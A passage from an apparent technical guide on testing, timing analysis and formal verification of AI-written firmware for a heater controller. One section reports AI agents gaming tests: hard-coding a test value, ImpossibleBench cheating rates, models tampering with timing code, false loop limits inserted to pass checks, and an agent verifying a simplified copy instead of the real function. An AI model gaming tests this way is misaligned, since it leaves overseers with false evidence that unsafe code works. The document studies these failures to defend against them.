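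A person who pulls the wire by hand will probably not disconnect it during a reading. At a common bus speed, each reading takes about 0.3 ms, and there are ten a second, so the bus is busy only 0.3% of the time. The test rig should monitor the bus and disconnect the wire at a chosen bit.

Similarly, if someone presses the stop button before the firmware enables its interrupt, the firmware may never detect the press. The firmware should therefore also check whether the button is down before it first switches the heater on. An emulator can test presses at 0.1 ms intervals throughout a 50 ms start-up in 500 runs, and a few runs on the board can confirm the result.

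A dip in the supply voltage can reset the sensor while the processor keeps running. If the firmware configures the sensor only at start-up, new readings may then stop. The team should test dips of several depths and durations, many times each, and require the heater to switch off whenever new readings stop. It should also cut the power at random moments during a settings save and a firmware update.

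The safeguards need their own tests. A special build can stop the cut-off task on command, and the watchdog should then reset the chip within the 350 ms calculated earlier.

### Soak tests

A soak test runs the device for days or weeks under changing conditions. For the heater, the rig would vary the temperature, press the button and occasionally disconnect the sensor. The rig must also count resets, because a device that crashes repeatedly can appear healthy if the watchdog restarts it each time.

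Some faults take too long to wait for. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a two-week test would miss this mistake:

```c
if (now >= last + 5) { cutoff_check(latest); }   /* can fail near the overflow */
if (now - last >= 5) { cutoff_check(latest); }   /* works across it */
```

A test build can start a tick counter a few minutes before it overflows. Linux sets the starting value of its own 32-bit tick counter so that it overflows about five minutes after start-up. To check flash wear, the team can count erasures for an hour and compare the rate with the chip's rating.

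### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of the code, or of its decisions, that the tests exercise. Take the rule for switching on the heater:

```c
if (enabled && below_target && !fault) heater_on();
else heater_off();
```

Two tests are enough to run both lines. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires at level A, is stricter. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four do so here:

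| Test | Enabled | Below target | No fault | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Off |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Off |

Tests 2 to 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition and have a different outcome. Testing every combination of conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions joined in this way, MC/DC needs 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for exhaustive testing.

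Full coverage does not show that the code meets its requirements. If the agent forgot the fault condition and wrote `if (enabled && below_target)`, three tests would give 100% MC/DC coverage, and none would need to involve a fault. The requirement may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, it may not specify whether the heater can restart by itself once a fault clears, and measuring coverage would not reveal that omission.

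A test can also reach full line coverage without checking any results. Mutation testing exposes this weakness by making small changes to the code, such as replacing the 60 °C limit with 61 °C or deleting a condition. If all the tests still pass after such a change, they don't check that detail.

The team should therefore write tests from the requirements first, then use coverage to find code the tests don't reach. That code may be unnecessary, or a test or requirement may be missing.

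### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

A model that makes the scaling error described earlier can repeat it in the test:

```c
int32_t celsius(int16_t raw) { return raw / 256; }

assert(celsius(5120) == 20);   /* passes, but the sensor means 40 °C */
```

In an example from the TMP117's datasheet, a raw value of 3,200 means 25 °C, but this function returns 12.

Running more tests of this kind doesn't help much. In the control-loop benchmark by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the small model qwen3.5-9B ran its own tests an average of 38.5 times per attempt and succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts. The strongest model, gpt-5.4, ran its tests an average of 2.6 times and succeeded in 14. This shows that a long record of passing tests can be poor evidence that the code works, though it doesn't show that testing is harmful, because the models differ in ability.

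Code and its tests are less likely to share a mistake if they are written separately. When Zhao and colleagues had agents build peripheral models, a different agent wrote the tests from the specification without seeing the peripheral model's code. A reviewer from another AI model family then checked both. All the agents still relied on the same specification, so a person had to approve it first.

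### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test by dishonest means. If the visible test sets the sensor to 65 °C and expects pin 13 to go low, this code passes:

```c
if (reading == 65) heater_off();
```

The best evidence that agents cheat on tests comes from general software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that some models, when asked to make a program faster, had tampered with the code that timed it. Newer models may behave differently, and neither result shows how often this happens in firmware work.

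Hidden tests are the most direct remedy, but EmbedGym had to tighten some of its hidden tests because they accepted constant or outdated outputs.

Hidden tests should check only what the written requirements state, or they will reject correct programs. They can also become less useful when repeated, because an agent that learns after each attempt whether it passed can keep changing the code until it passes, without understanding the fault. The team should therefore keep a final set of tests that runs only once and uses different temperatures and timings from the earlier ones.

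Checks on the hardware's physical state are harder to cheat than checks on the firmware's output. An agent can make the firmware print "heater off", but it can't fake a reading from a separate current meter unless it has access to the meter's software or records.

### A pipeline that tests and repairs FreeRTOS code

Some researchers have joined these steps into an automatic loop. In September 2025, Abtahi and Azim described a pipeline for AI-written FreeRTOS firmware:

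1. GPT-4 writes the firmware.
2. The pipeline runs it in the QEMU emulator, sends it malformed inputs and applies two static analysers.
3. It sorts the problems by type and passes the reports to GPT-4.
4. GPT-4 writes a repair, and the tests run again.

Three additional AI agents look for threats, suggest ways to make the code faster and check compliance with standards. The pipeline repaired 92.4% of the vulnerabilities it had identified, compared with 67.3% without these agents. The 37.3% improvement given in the paper is relative, and the absolute difference is 25.1 percentage points.

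The 92.4% repair rate counts only the problems that the pipeline found. If the firmware had 100 vulnerabilities and the tests found 40, repairing 37 would give a rate of 92.5% and leave 63 unrepaired. The log search described earlier would also miss silent memory errors. Abtahi and Azim don't report how many vulnerabilities they identified, so the figure's statistical uncertainty is unknown, and they left further measurement of code coverage to future work.

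The result is also weak evidence about behavior on real hardware. All the tests ran in an emulator, which Abtahi and Azim acknowledge can't fully reproduce real timing or peripherals. One of their standard repairs for race conditions is a mutex, a lock that lets only one task use shared data at a time. FreeRTOS doesn't allow interrupt handlers to use mutexes, so this repair would not work for the stop request that the heater lost to an interrupt.

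A more informative trial would plant a known number of faults in working firmware, including some that cause no crash or message. The testers could then check each repair on a real board and report how many faults the pipeline found, how many it repaired and how many it introduced.

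## Bounding execution time, interrupt delay and stack use

A safety argument requires a limit on how long the heater's cut-off check can take in any run, because a test rig can show only that the check finished on time in the runs it recorded. It also requires limits on how long an interrupt can wait and how much memory nested function calls can use.

A low average execution time doesn't guarantee that code meets its deadlines. Suppose a check runs 200 times a second and must finish within 5 ms each time. If it normally takes 0.4 ms but one run in a thousand takes 6 ms, it misses its deadline about once every five seconds, even though the average is only about 0.406 ms.

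### Measuring the longest run

The simplest way to estimate maximum execution time is to read a timer before and after the code, vary the inputs and keep the highest result. The true maximum may be higher. A standard survey, *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, explains that the worst-case input is generally unknown and that programs usually have too many possible executions to test. Teams often add a safety margin, such as 20%, but an untested path may take ten times as long as the slowest measured run.

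Some researchers estimate worst-case execution time with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the longest observed times and extrapolates. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) notes that this can give tight bounds but is subject to uncertainty about the model. The curve also can't account for an error path that never ran during measurement.

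### Adding up the longest path

Static analysis calculates a bound without running the program. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, describe an open-source tool that does this for two inexpensive microcontrollers. It takes three steps:

1. Find the maximum number of passes through each loop.
2. Work out how many clock cycles each straight run of instructions can take on that chip.
3. Search for the most expensive path through the program that respects the loop limits.

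The second step depends heavily on the hardware. On the ESP32-C6, a simple addition takes 1 cycle, reading internal memory takes 3 and reading a pin register takes 38. If an instruction isn't in the cache and has to come from flash memory, fetching it takes about 347 cycles.

Take this loop, which adds up sensor readings:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)   /* n is at most 16 */
    sum += reading[i];
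```

Suppose each pass takes 8 cycles and the loop's code fits in one cache line. If the tool can prove that the code stays in the cache after the first pass, the bound is 347 + 16 × 8 = 475 cycles. If it can't, it must count a miss on every pass, and the bound is 16 × (347 + 8) = 5,680 cycles. Both bounds are safe, but the second is about twelve times as high.

Hölscher and colleagues compared their bounds with measurements of standard test programs on real chips. These are four of the results for the ESP32-C6:

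| Program | Longest measured run, cycles | Calculated bound, cycles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transform | 2,288 | 2,590 | 1.1 |
| Checksum | 28,280 | 61,521 | 2.2 |
| Bubble sort | 83,272 | 256,785 | 3.1 |
| Quicksort | 3,232 | 1,185,475 | 367 |

No measurement on either chip exceeded a bound that the tool had reported as safe, and the median ratio of bound to measured time on the ESP32-C6 was about 2. The true maximum lies between the measured time and the bound. Each program ran five times with the same input, so some of the gap comes from inputs that don't trigger the worst case and some from the tool's cautious assumptions. A bound 367 times the measured time is of little use for planning, but the team can use it to identify code to simplify.

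On the other chip, an MSP430, the tool marked eight bounds as unsafe because it couldn't analyse some library routines, and measured times exceeded five of them. One program took 945 million cycles, while its calculated bound was 527,119. Many small chips have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic and use library routines instead, so one `float` in AI-written code can add a lot of computation that isn't visible in the source.

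### Combining measurement and analysis

A hybrid method times short pieces of the program on the chip, then uses static analysis to find the combination that takes longest. This avoids the need for a complete model of the processor, but the time used for each piece is still only the longest observed.

Even LLTA's bounds depend partly on measurement, because its developers measured the instruction timings themselves. They do not claim that the resulting chip models are correct, and an error in a model would affect every bound computed from it without being noticed. A "proven" bound therefore always depends on stated assumptions.

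Electronic Design's *Don’t Do It* (2026) recommends combining static, dynamic and hardware analysis, especially for multicore chips. Cores that share memory can slow each other down, so a task may take longer in the finished product than it did when timed alone.

Caches, loops and slow hardware affect the methods differently:

| | Measurement | Static analysis | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Repeated test runs keep the code in the cache, so the result may be too low | Counts a miss wherever it can't prove a hit, so the bound may be too high | Needs measurements that start with an empty cache |
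| Loop with no limit | Shows only the passes that happened to occur | Gives no bound | Gives no bound |
| Waiting for hardware | Shows how quickly a working part answers | Needs a limit in the code or an assumed one | Needs the same limit, and a test with the part disconnected |

The earlier loop that waited for the sensor had no limit, so no static tool could bound it. This version has one:

```c
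int wait_ready(void) {
    for (int tries = 0; tries < 2000; tries++)
        if (I2C_STATUS & READY) return 0;
    return -1;   /* the caller must switch the heater off */
}
```

If each pass takes 45 cycles, the wait lasts at most 90,000 cycles, or 0.56 ms at 160 MHz. A faster clock would shorten the wait, so the team has to recheck the limit whenever the clock speed changes.

A compiler can enforce such limits. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) presents a compiler plug-in that rejects a function marked as real-time if it allocates memory or contains a loop that the plug-in cannot bound. On 29 benchmark programs, the plug-in bounded 142 of 220 loops without help from the programmer. For a routine that empties a serial port's buffer, the programmer had to supply the limit of 16 passes because the hardware determines it.

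The plug-in counts abstract cost units, so it can't show that a function finishes within 5 ms. An agent could also get past the build error by inserting a false loop limit. The plug-in lists every limit it accepted without verification, and a reviewer should check that list.

### Does every task meet its deadline?

A task can have a short execution time and still finish late because other code runs first. In many RTOS programs, each task has a fixed priority and the processor always runs the most urgent task that is ready. The longest time from when a task is due until it finishes is then:

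R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tj⌉ × Cj

- R is the task's worst-case response time.
- C is its own WCET.
- B is the longest time that lower-priority code can block it, for example by holding a lock or disabling interrupts.
- Tj and Cj are the period and WCET of each higher-priority task j, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- ⌈R / Tj⌉ is R divided by Tj, rounded up. It gives the number of times that task j can start before this task finishes.

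R appears on both sides of the equation, so engineers start with R = C + B and recalculate until R stops changing. If R exceeds the deadline, the task can be late.

Suppose the heater's tasks have these WCETs, with the most urgent task first:

| Task | WCET | Period and deadline | Share of processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off check | 1 ms | 5 ms | 20% |
| Heater control | 2 ms | 10 ms | 20% |
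| Telemetry | 5 ms | 50 ms | 10% |

The processor is 50% loaded. With no blocking, the calculation for telemetry goes like this:

| Starting R | Own time | Cut-off checks | Heater control | New R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 5 ms | 1 × 1 ms | 1 × 2 ms | 8 ms |
| 8 ms | 5 ms | 2 × 1 ms | 1 × 2 ms | 9 ms |
| 9 ms | 5 ms | 2 × 1 ms | 1 × 2 ms | 9 ms |

Telemetry therefore finishes within 9 ms. Heater control finishes within 3 ms and the cut-off check within 1 ms, so all three tasks meet their deadlines.

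The example leaves out the time to switch between tasks, usually a few microseconds, and interrupt handlers, which belong in the sum as tasks of the highest priority. Each handler needs a period, which is the shortest possible time between its interrupts. A mechanical button can bounce and raise many interrupts for one press, so the firmware may have to ignore further presses for a few milliseconds.

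### A repair that blocks the cut-off

Suppose an agent has to fix the earlier race in which a temperature could get the wrong timestamp. It changes telemetry like this:

```c
void telemetry(void) {
    __disable_irq();
    copy_readings(&packet);   /* a few microseconds */
    build_message(&packet);   /* the rest of the 5 ms */
    __enable_irq();
}
```

This fixes the race, but the RTOS can't switch to another task while interrupts are off, so telemetry can now block the cut-off check for 5 ms. The check's response time can then reach 1 + 5 = 6 ms, which exceeds its 5 ms deadline.

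The load is still 50%. Heater control can now take 9 ms, within its 10 ms limit, and telemetry's worst case improves from 9 to 8 ms. Someone who looked only at processor load and telemetry speed would think the change was harmless.

It also breaks the written requirement to switch the heater off within 10 ms of a reading above 60 °C. If that reading arrives just after one check has read the temperature, the next check is due almost 5 ms later and may take 6 ms to finish, for a total of nearly 11 ms.

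A test could easily miss this. If all three tasks start together, telemetry runs from 3 ms to 8 ms, and the cut-off check scheduled for 5 ms finishes at 9 ms, within its deadline. But if telemetry first becomes ready at 4.9 ms, perhaps because it waited for the serial link, the check finishes at 10.9 ms and is late.

Moving `__enable_irq()` up one line fixes this, because interrupts are then off only while the code copies the readings. The time interrupts are blocked falls from 5 ms to a few microseconds.

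The faulty version also delays other interrupts. The stop button's handler may wait 5 ms, which a person wouldn't notice. But about 58 bytes can arrive in that time on a serial link at 115,200 bits per second, and a driver that collects each byte in an interrupt handler would lose most of them.

To find such delays, firmware can hold a spare pin high while interrupts are disabled, and the test rig can record the longest pulse. This again gives only the longest observed time. Static analysis of the code between the calls that disable and re-enable interrupts can give an upper bound.

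### Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder resets

Locks cause a less obvious kind of blocking. Suppose telemetry locks the shared temperature for 0.1 ms while it makes a copy, and the cut-off check needs the same lock. The check should wait at most 0.1 ms, but if heater control becomes ready during that time, it interrupts telemetry and runs for 2 ms while telemetry still holds the lock. The cut-off check, the most urgent task, then has to wait for heater control, which is less urgent and doesn't use the lock, a problem called priority inversion.

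In this case, the check takes up to 1 + 0.1 + 2 = 3.1 ms, which is still acceptable. If an agent then adds a display task that runs for 3 ms at a middle priority, the total becomes 6.1 ms and the check can miss its deadline, even though the new code does not read or change the temperature.

The usual remedy is priority inheritance. While the cut-off check waits for the lock, telemetry runs at the check's priority, so heater control and the display task can't interrupt it. B is then 0.1 ms, and the check finishes within 1.1 ms.

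In the classic case, the computer on NASA's Pathfinder lander reset itself several times on Mars in 1997. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1998) is a first-hand account by the leader of the flight software team. A high-priority task had to distribute instrument data every eighth of a second. It needed a lock that a low-priority weather task was holding, and several medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running. Another task then found that the distribution hadn't finished and reset the computer. The lander kept the data it had already collected, but the rest of that day's work had to wait until the next day.

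The lock was inside a function of the VxWorks operating system. The system's maker had left priority inheritance off in that function to improve performance, and the setting that controlled it was undocumented. Reeves says in a later article, *Priority Inversion*, that the team saw the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it. The tests before launch hadn't covered data rates as high as those on Mars.

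After the resets, engineers ran the same activities in the laboratory with event recording on and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They then turned on priority inheritance for that lock. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had published a paper on the method in 1990 (Jones and Reeves, 1997).

The same mistake is easy to make today in FreeRTOS, where mutexes have priority inheritance but binary semaphores don't. Code that uses a binary semaphore as a lock compiles and usually works, so a reviewer has to check which one the generated code uses.

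### A stack bound

Each function call puts its local variables and return address on the stack, a region of memory that firmware usually gives a fixed size. Engineers calculate the most stack a program can need by adding the stack use of the deepest chain of calls to that of all the interrupt handlers that can run on top of it.

For a bare-metal version of the heater with a single stack, the sum might be:

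| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Main loop | 64 |
| `telemetry` | 96 |
| `build_message` | 240 |
| `write_number` | 80 |
| Sensor handler, with saved registers | 104 |
| Stop button handler, with saved registers | 72 |
| Total | 656 |

The stop button's handler has a higher priority than the sensor's, so both can be on the stack at once. If neither could interrupt the other, only the larger handler's stack use would count toward the total. A stack of 1,024 bytes leaves 368 bytes to spare.

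Suppose an agent adds `char line[512];` as a local variable in `build_message`. Without interrupts, the program then needs 992 bytes of stack, which still fits. If either interrupt arrives at the deepest point, the stack overflows and the handler overwrites whatever is next to it, perhaps the temperature limit. As with the silent memory errors described earlier, the program may not crash.

Recursion, in which a function calls itself, can hide the fault for longer. Suppose `write_number` calls itself once for each digit, using 80 bytes each time, and telemetry uses it to print the running time in milliseconds. The eighth digit appears after 2.8 hours, when the program needs 480 + 7 × 80 = 1,040 bytes and overflows the stack even without an interrupt. Stack use cannot be bounded without a known limit on the recursion.

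GCC's `-fstack-usage` option reports each function's stack use, but someone still has to add up the figures along each call chain. Calls through function pointers make this harder because the source may not show which function will run. With an RTOS, each task has its own stack and needs its own calculation. On many Arm chips, interrupt handlers use a separate stack.

A team can also fill the stack with a known pattern, run the device and see how much of the pattern survives. This shows the deepest stack use during that run, which can be well below the possible maximum. If the team also protects a small area at the end of the stack, a memory protection unit can stop the program when the stack overflows into it.

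### What researchers have measured in AI-written code

The broadest measurements on a real microcontroller come from Jabrw and Sarhan, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Arduino Code Generation*. They asked six models for 31 small programs in April 2025 and ran the results on an Arduino Uno. Of the 186 programs, 156 worked at the first attempt. The table compares these with versions that the researchers had optimised by hand:

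| | Better than by hand | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution time | 61 | 60 | 35 |
| Flash memory | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Working memory | 21 | 104 | 31 |

Even these older models often wrote code as fast and small as a careful person's. But each execution time comes from a single recorded run, with input and output excluded, so it doesn't measure the worst case. The memory figures, taken from the Arduino development software, include global variables but not the stack. Some of the failed programs contained needless infinite loops, which would prevent any timing bound.

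Energy results are further removed from firmware. *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (2025) compared 363 model-written programs with human ones. The human programs were 16% more efficient on a server and 3% more efficient on a Raspberry Pi, but the model-written programs were 25% more efficient on a PC. Since the ranking changed between ordinary computers, a team has to measure energy on its own device. A battery-powered microcontroller saves most of its energy by sleeping, so one loop that keeps it awake could matter more than any of these differences.

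Measuring a chip's current draw can reveal other faults too. *An Open-Source Power Measurement Platform for System-Level Semiconductor Testing* (2026) recorded the current drawn by an ESP32 as it ran model-written C code. Several programs crashed and restarted the chip, which affected the recorded current.

### The published 8.6 ms figure

Abtahi and Azim report a "worst-case execution time" of 8.6 ms for FreeRTOS code from their repair pipeline. They define this as the longest time across multiple runs. They timed the runs with FreeRTOS's tick counter in the QEMU emulator, not on a real device. A tick often lasts 1 ms, which would be coarse for a result given to a tenth of a millisecond.

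The 8.6 ms is therefore the longest time observed in an emulator, not a proven bound. If the task had a 10 ms deadline, nobody could rely on the apparent 1.4 ms of spare time. A useful report of an observed maximum gives the number of runs, the inputs, the hardware and the compiler settings. A proven bound applies to one particular binary, and a report of it gives the loop limits and chip model used to calculate it.

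The comparison within the study is more informative. The code took up to 12.8 ms when the model worked alone and 8.4 ms with an AI agent that suggested performance improvements. This is some evidence that models can make slow firmware faster when they receive timing results, but not that they can guarantee it will meet a deadline.

### Can models estimate or repair timing?

Language models may help find the inputs that make a program slow. Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, trained a small model to describe the conditions that lead to an algorithm's worst case, and it did better than much larger models. Testers could use such conditions to choose better inputs for timing tests, but the conditions don't account for cache misses or the cycles a particular chip needs.

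*PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) addresses the theory behind response-time calculations by using models to write computer-checked versions of proofs that tasks will meet their deadlines. A correct proof supports the method, but the engineer must still supply correct values for C and B.

Tests of coding agents largely leave out execution time, interrupt delay and stack use. Huang and colleagues found that 12% of the 125 developer posts they analysed were about RTOS scheduling and task management. This was the fourth most common topic, and their benchmark covers only the top three. The control-loop tasks by García-Carrasco and colleagues check that firmware reacts to a timeout, but don't check how long its code could take to run. In EmbedGym, agents can inspect the hardware's state at millisecond resolution, which is too coarse to show a delay of a few microseconds.

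No published study appears to have measured how often agents write firmware that passes a full timing and stack analysis, or how often they can repair firmware that fails one. A team can give an agent the analyser's report and let it revise the code, as Hölscher and colleagues suggest for students. As with the source analysers, the agent shouldn't be able to change this analyser's settings, which include the loop limits, task periods and chip model.

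## Proving properties of firmware with formal methods

A test of the heater's temperature conversion can try all 65,536 sensor values. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A formal proof covers all of them by treating each input as an unknown, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. It can also cover every order of events if the engineer includes interrupts in the model of the system.

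A formal proof about firmware applies to the real device only as far as the device matches the model used in the proof. For example, a proof can rule out every invalid write to an array without showing that the device is wired correctly.

| Method | Tools | What the engineer writes | What the tool decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | CBMC and ESBMC for C, Kani for Rust | A short function like a unit test, the property to check and limits on loops | Whether any run within those limits breaks the property |
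| Deductive verification | Frama-C for C, SPARK for Ada, Verus for Rust | A contract for each function and a fact about each loop | Whether each function meets its contract, for any number of loop passes |
| Proof assistant | Isabelle, Rocq, Lean | A theorem about the program, and its proof | Whether every step of the proof follows |

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker works in four steps:

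1. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body.
2. It translates the program into a logical formula in which the inputs are unknowns.
3. It adds the claim that the property fails somewhere.
4. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true.

If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample, an input that makes the program violate the property. If none exist, the property holds for every run that the formula covers.

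CBMC can miss faults because its formula contains a fixed number of copies of the loop body. If a loop can run 16 times and the formula has only ten copies, CBMC misses a fault on the eleventh pass. It can therefore add an "unwinding assertion", which fails if the loop could run more times than the formula covers.

This check is useful for firmware. If the engineer lets the sensor's status register return any value, the ready bit may never be set. The earlier loop, which waited for the sensor without a time limit, then fails the unwinding assertion no matter how many copies of the loop body the engineer allows.

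Proofs usually need little computing time or memory. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, collected 2,005 proofs from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. The typical harness, the function that sets up a proof, was seven lines long, and the typical proof took 0.62 seconds. About 97% finished within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The human work takes longer, because someone has to choose the loop limits and decide what to assume about the surrounding code. Engineers at Amazon Web Services verified about 1,500 lines of code per person-month.

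### A ring buffer, from fault to proof

The heater receives commands over its serial link. An interrupt handler stores each byte in an eight-byte array, and the main loop takes it out later. After the last slot, both continue from the first, which makes the array a ring buffer:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#define SIZE 8u
volatile uint8_t buf[SIZE];
volatile uint8_t head;   /* next slot to fill; only put changes it */
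volatile uint8_t tail;   /* next slot to empty; only get changes it */

static uint8_t advance(uint8_t i) {
    i++;
    return (i > SIZE) ? 0 : i;
}
int put(uint8_t byte) {            /* the serial handler calls this */
    uint8_t next = advance(head);
    if (next == tail) return 0;    /* full: drop the byte */
    buf[head] = byte;
    head = next;
    return 1;
}
int get(uint8_t *byte) {           /* the main loop calls this */
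    if (tail == head) return 0;    /* empty */
    *byte = buf[tail];
    tail = advance(tail);
    return 1;
}
```

`advance` should turn 7 into 0, but it returns 8, because 8 is not greater than 8. The handler can then write to `buf[8]`, one byte past the end of the array.

An ordinary test could easily miss this bug because `get` uses the same faulty `advance`, so it also reads `buf[8]` and normally returns the right bytes in order. But every ninth byte overwrites whatever variable follows the array. If that variable is a one-byte temperature cut-off set to 60 °C, the letter T, stored as 84, raises it to 84 °C.

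This CBMC harness exposes the fault:

```c
uint8_t nondet_uint8(void);        /* no body: CBMC tries every value */

void harness(void) {
    uint8_t byte = nondet_uint8();
    head = nondet_uint8();
    tail = nondet_uint8();
    __CPROVER_assume(head < SIZE && tail < SIZE);
    if (nondet_uint8()) put(byte); else get(&byte);
    __CPROVER_assert(head < SIZE && tail < SIZE, "indexes in range");
}
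```

The harness starts from any valid pair of indexes, makes one call and requires the indexes to be valid afterwards. CBMC could report this counterexample:

| Event | `head` | `tail` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 |
| `advance(7)` returns 8, which differs from `tail`, so the buffer does not look full | 7 | 3 |
| `put` stores the byte in `buf[7]`, which is still inside the array | 7 | 3 |
| `put` sets `head` to 8, and the assertion fails | 8 | 3 |

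The repair is one character:

```c
return (i >= SIZE) ? 0 : i;
```

The solver now finds no counterexample. Both indexes start at 0, and each call leads from one valid state to another, so they stay in range after any number of calls. A harness that started with an empty buffer and made only seven calls would have accepted the faulty version, because `head` first reaches 8 on the eighth call.

The harness runs each call from start to finish, but on the device an interrupt can arrive partway through `get`. Standard bounded model checkers assume that one thing happens at a time, so *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) excludes programs with race-prone shared memory from its automated proofs. An engineer can model the interrupt by hand, inserting an optional call to `put` between each pair of memory accesses in a copy of `get`. The corrected code passes this check too, because `put` never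 changes `tail` and `get` never changes `head`.

Several assumptions remain:

- Only one handler calls `put`. If a more urgent handler also called it, both could write to the same slot.
- The processor reads or writes an index in one step. This is true of a single byte, but an 8-bit chip needs two steps for a 16-bit index.
- The compiler keeps the accesses in order. CBMC follows the order in the source, so it would also accept an array without `volatile`, although the compiled `get` might then free a slot before reading it.
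- The handler runs in time. If other code disables interrupts for 5 ms, the serial hardware can lose bytes before `put` runs.

### Contracts and loop invariants

In deductive verification, each function has a contract. For Frama-C, the engineer writes it as a special comment in a language called ACSL:

```c
/*@ requires i < 8;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result == (i == 7 ? 0 : i + 1); */
static uint8_t advance(uint8_t i);
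```

The function's contract requires the caller to pass an `i` below 8, and requires the function to return the next index and change nothing else. The tool proves once that the function's body meets the contract. At each call, it checks that the argument is below 8 and relies on the contract instead of the body. An agent can therefore rewrite one function without the team having to prove all the others again.

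For a loop, the engineer supplies an invariant, a fact that is true before every pass. This loop adds up 16-bit readings:

```c
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n && sum <= i * 65535;
    loop assigns i, sum; */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += reading[i];
```

The tool checks that the invariant is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. If `n` is at most 65,537, the total can't exceed 4,294,967,295, the largest unsigned 32-bit number. A bounded model checker would have to unroll the loop 65,537 times to prove the same bound.

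Finding an invariant takes skill, and only three of the 24 projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied contained any invariants. The proofs also need other hints. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) examined eight Rust systems that people had verified with Verus. The 849 functions and lemmas (intermediate results) it selected had an average of 54 lines of human-written proof each.

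### Proof assistants

A proof assistant can handle almost any theorem that an engineer can state precisely. The engineer builds the proof from small steps, and a small core program checks each one. A wrong step fails the check no matter who or what wrote the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its proof shows that a detailed model of the kernel does only what an abstract description permits, and that the C code does only what the detailed model permits. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof scripts. The original proof took about 20 person-years.

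CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the code it generates behaves as the source code does. That proof also took several person-years. Few firmware teams could consider a method that required so much work.

### How AI has changed the cost

Models can now write many of these proofs. The tool checks each proof, so a model's mistakes waste time but can't get a false statement accepted, provided the model can't change the statement or add assumptions.

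*KVerus* (2026) adds proofs to existing Rust projects and verified 23 functions in an operating system's memory manager that had no proof before. Its results and those of the three studies above are:

| Study | Task for the model | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Prove 849 functions and lemmas in Rust systems | 94% | $13.65 |
| Yang and colleagues | Prove 460 of them without people's helper lemmas | 87% | $52 |
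| Yang and colleagues | Do the same in the hardest project | 41% | $96 |
| *KVerus* | Write Verus proofs within whole projects | 51% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prove 660 seL4 theorems with a small model that runs locally | 52% | – |
| Amusuo and colleagues | Write CBMC harnesses for 57 parts of embedded operating systems | 93% | $3 |

The first three rows are for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so current models probably do better. Memorised answers don't explain its success, because it proved 93% of the tasks from one operating system that was not public when it was trained. Models also completed 33 proofs that the experts on an operating-system project had not yet finished.

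In all but the last row, people had already stated what to prove. Amusuo and colleagues left more to the model, which had to write the harness, set the loop limits and decide what to assume about the surrounding code, while conventional programs checked each choice. The target code came from Zephyr and two other operating systems for small devices, RIOT and Contiki-NG.

The researchers tested the proofs by putting 60 known vulnerabilities back into the code. The harnesses exposed 40 of them. Six of the others could not be triggered from the code that called the faulty function. The method also uncovered 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, at least five of which the projects had fixed by the time the study appeared. An ordinary coding agent with a simple prompt exposed only 17 of the 60. It often failed to build the real function, so it wrote a simpler copy and verified that instead.

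Each harness covered about 109 lines on average and took a little over two hours to generate. At that rate, 1,500 lines would cost about $40 and take 30 hours of computing, compared with Amazon's person-month. The comparison is rough because an expert's harness may describe the surrounding program more faithfully, but the price difference is large.

AI agents can also help verify whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, or at most about seven person-months for the two researchers. Verifying seL4, which is of similar size, took 20 person-years, but its team had to invent much of the method, and the two projects proved different theorems.

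The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, interrupts at any instant, DMA and power cuts. It exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. In one of the kernel bugs, two parts of the serial-port driver each checked that the transmit queue had room and then wrote to it. Each part passed its own proof, but the proofs could not be combined because both required exclusive control of the queue. On real hardware, the two parts could have overfilled the queue.

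The agents needed a lot of direction. They were good at writing proofs from a clear specification, but poor at inventing useful abstractions and at deciding which code should own shared data. Several times an agent spent days producing more and more lemmas without getting closer to the goal, so the researchers threw the work away and restated the task.

There is less evidence about proofs of firmware that AI itself wrote:

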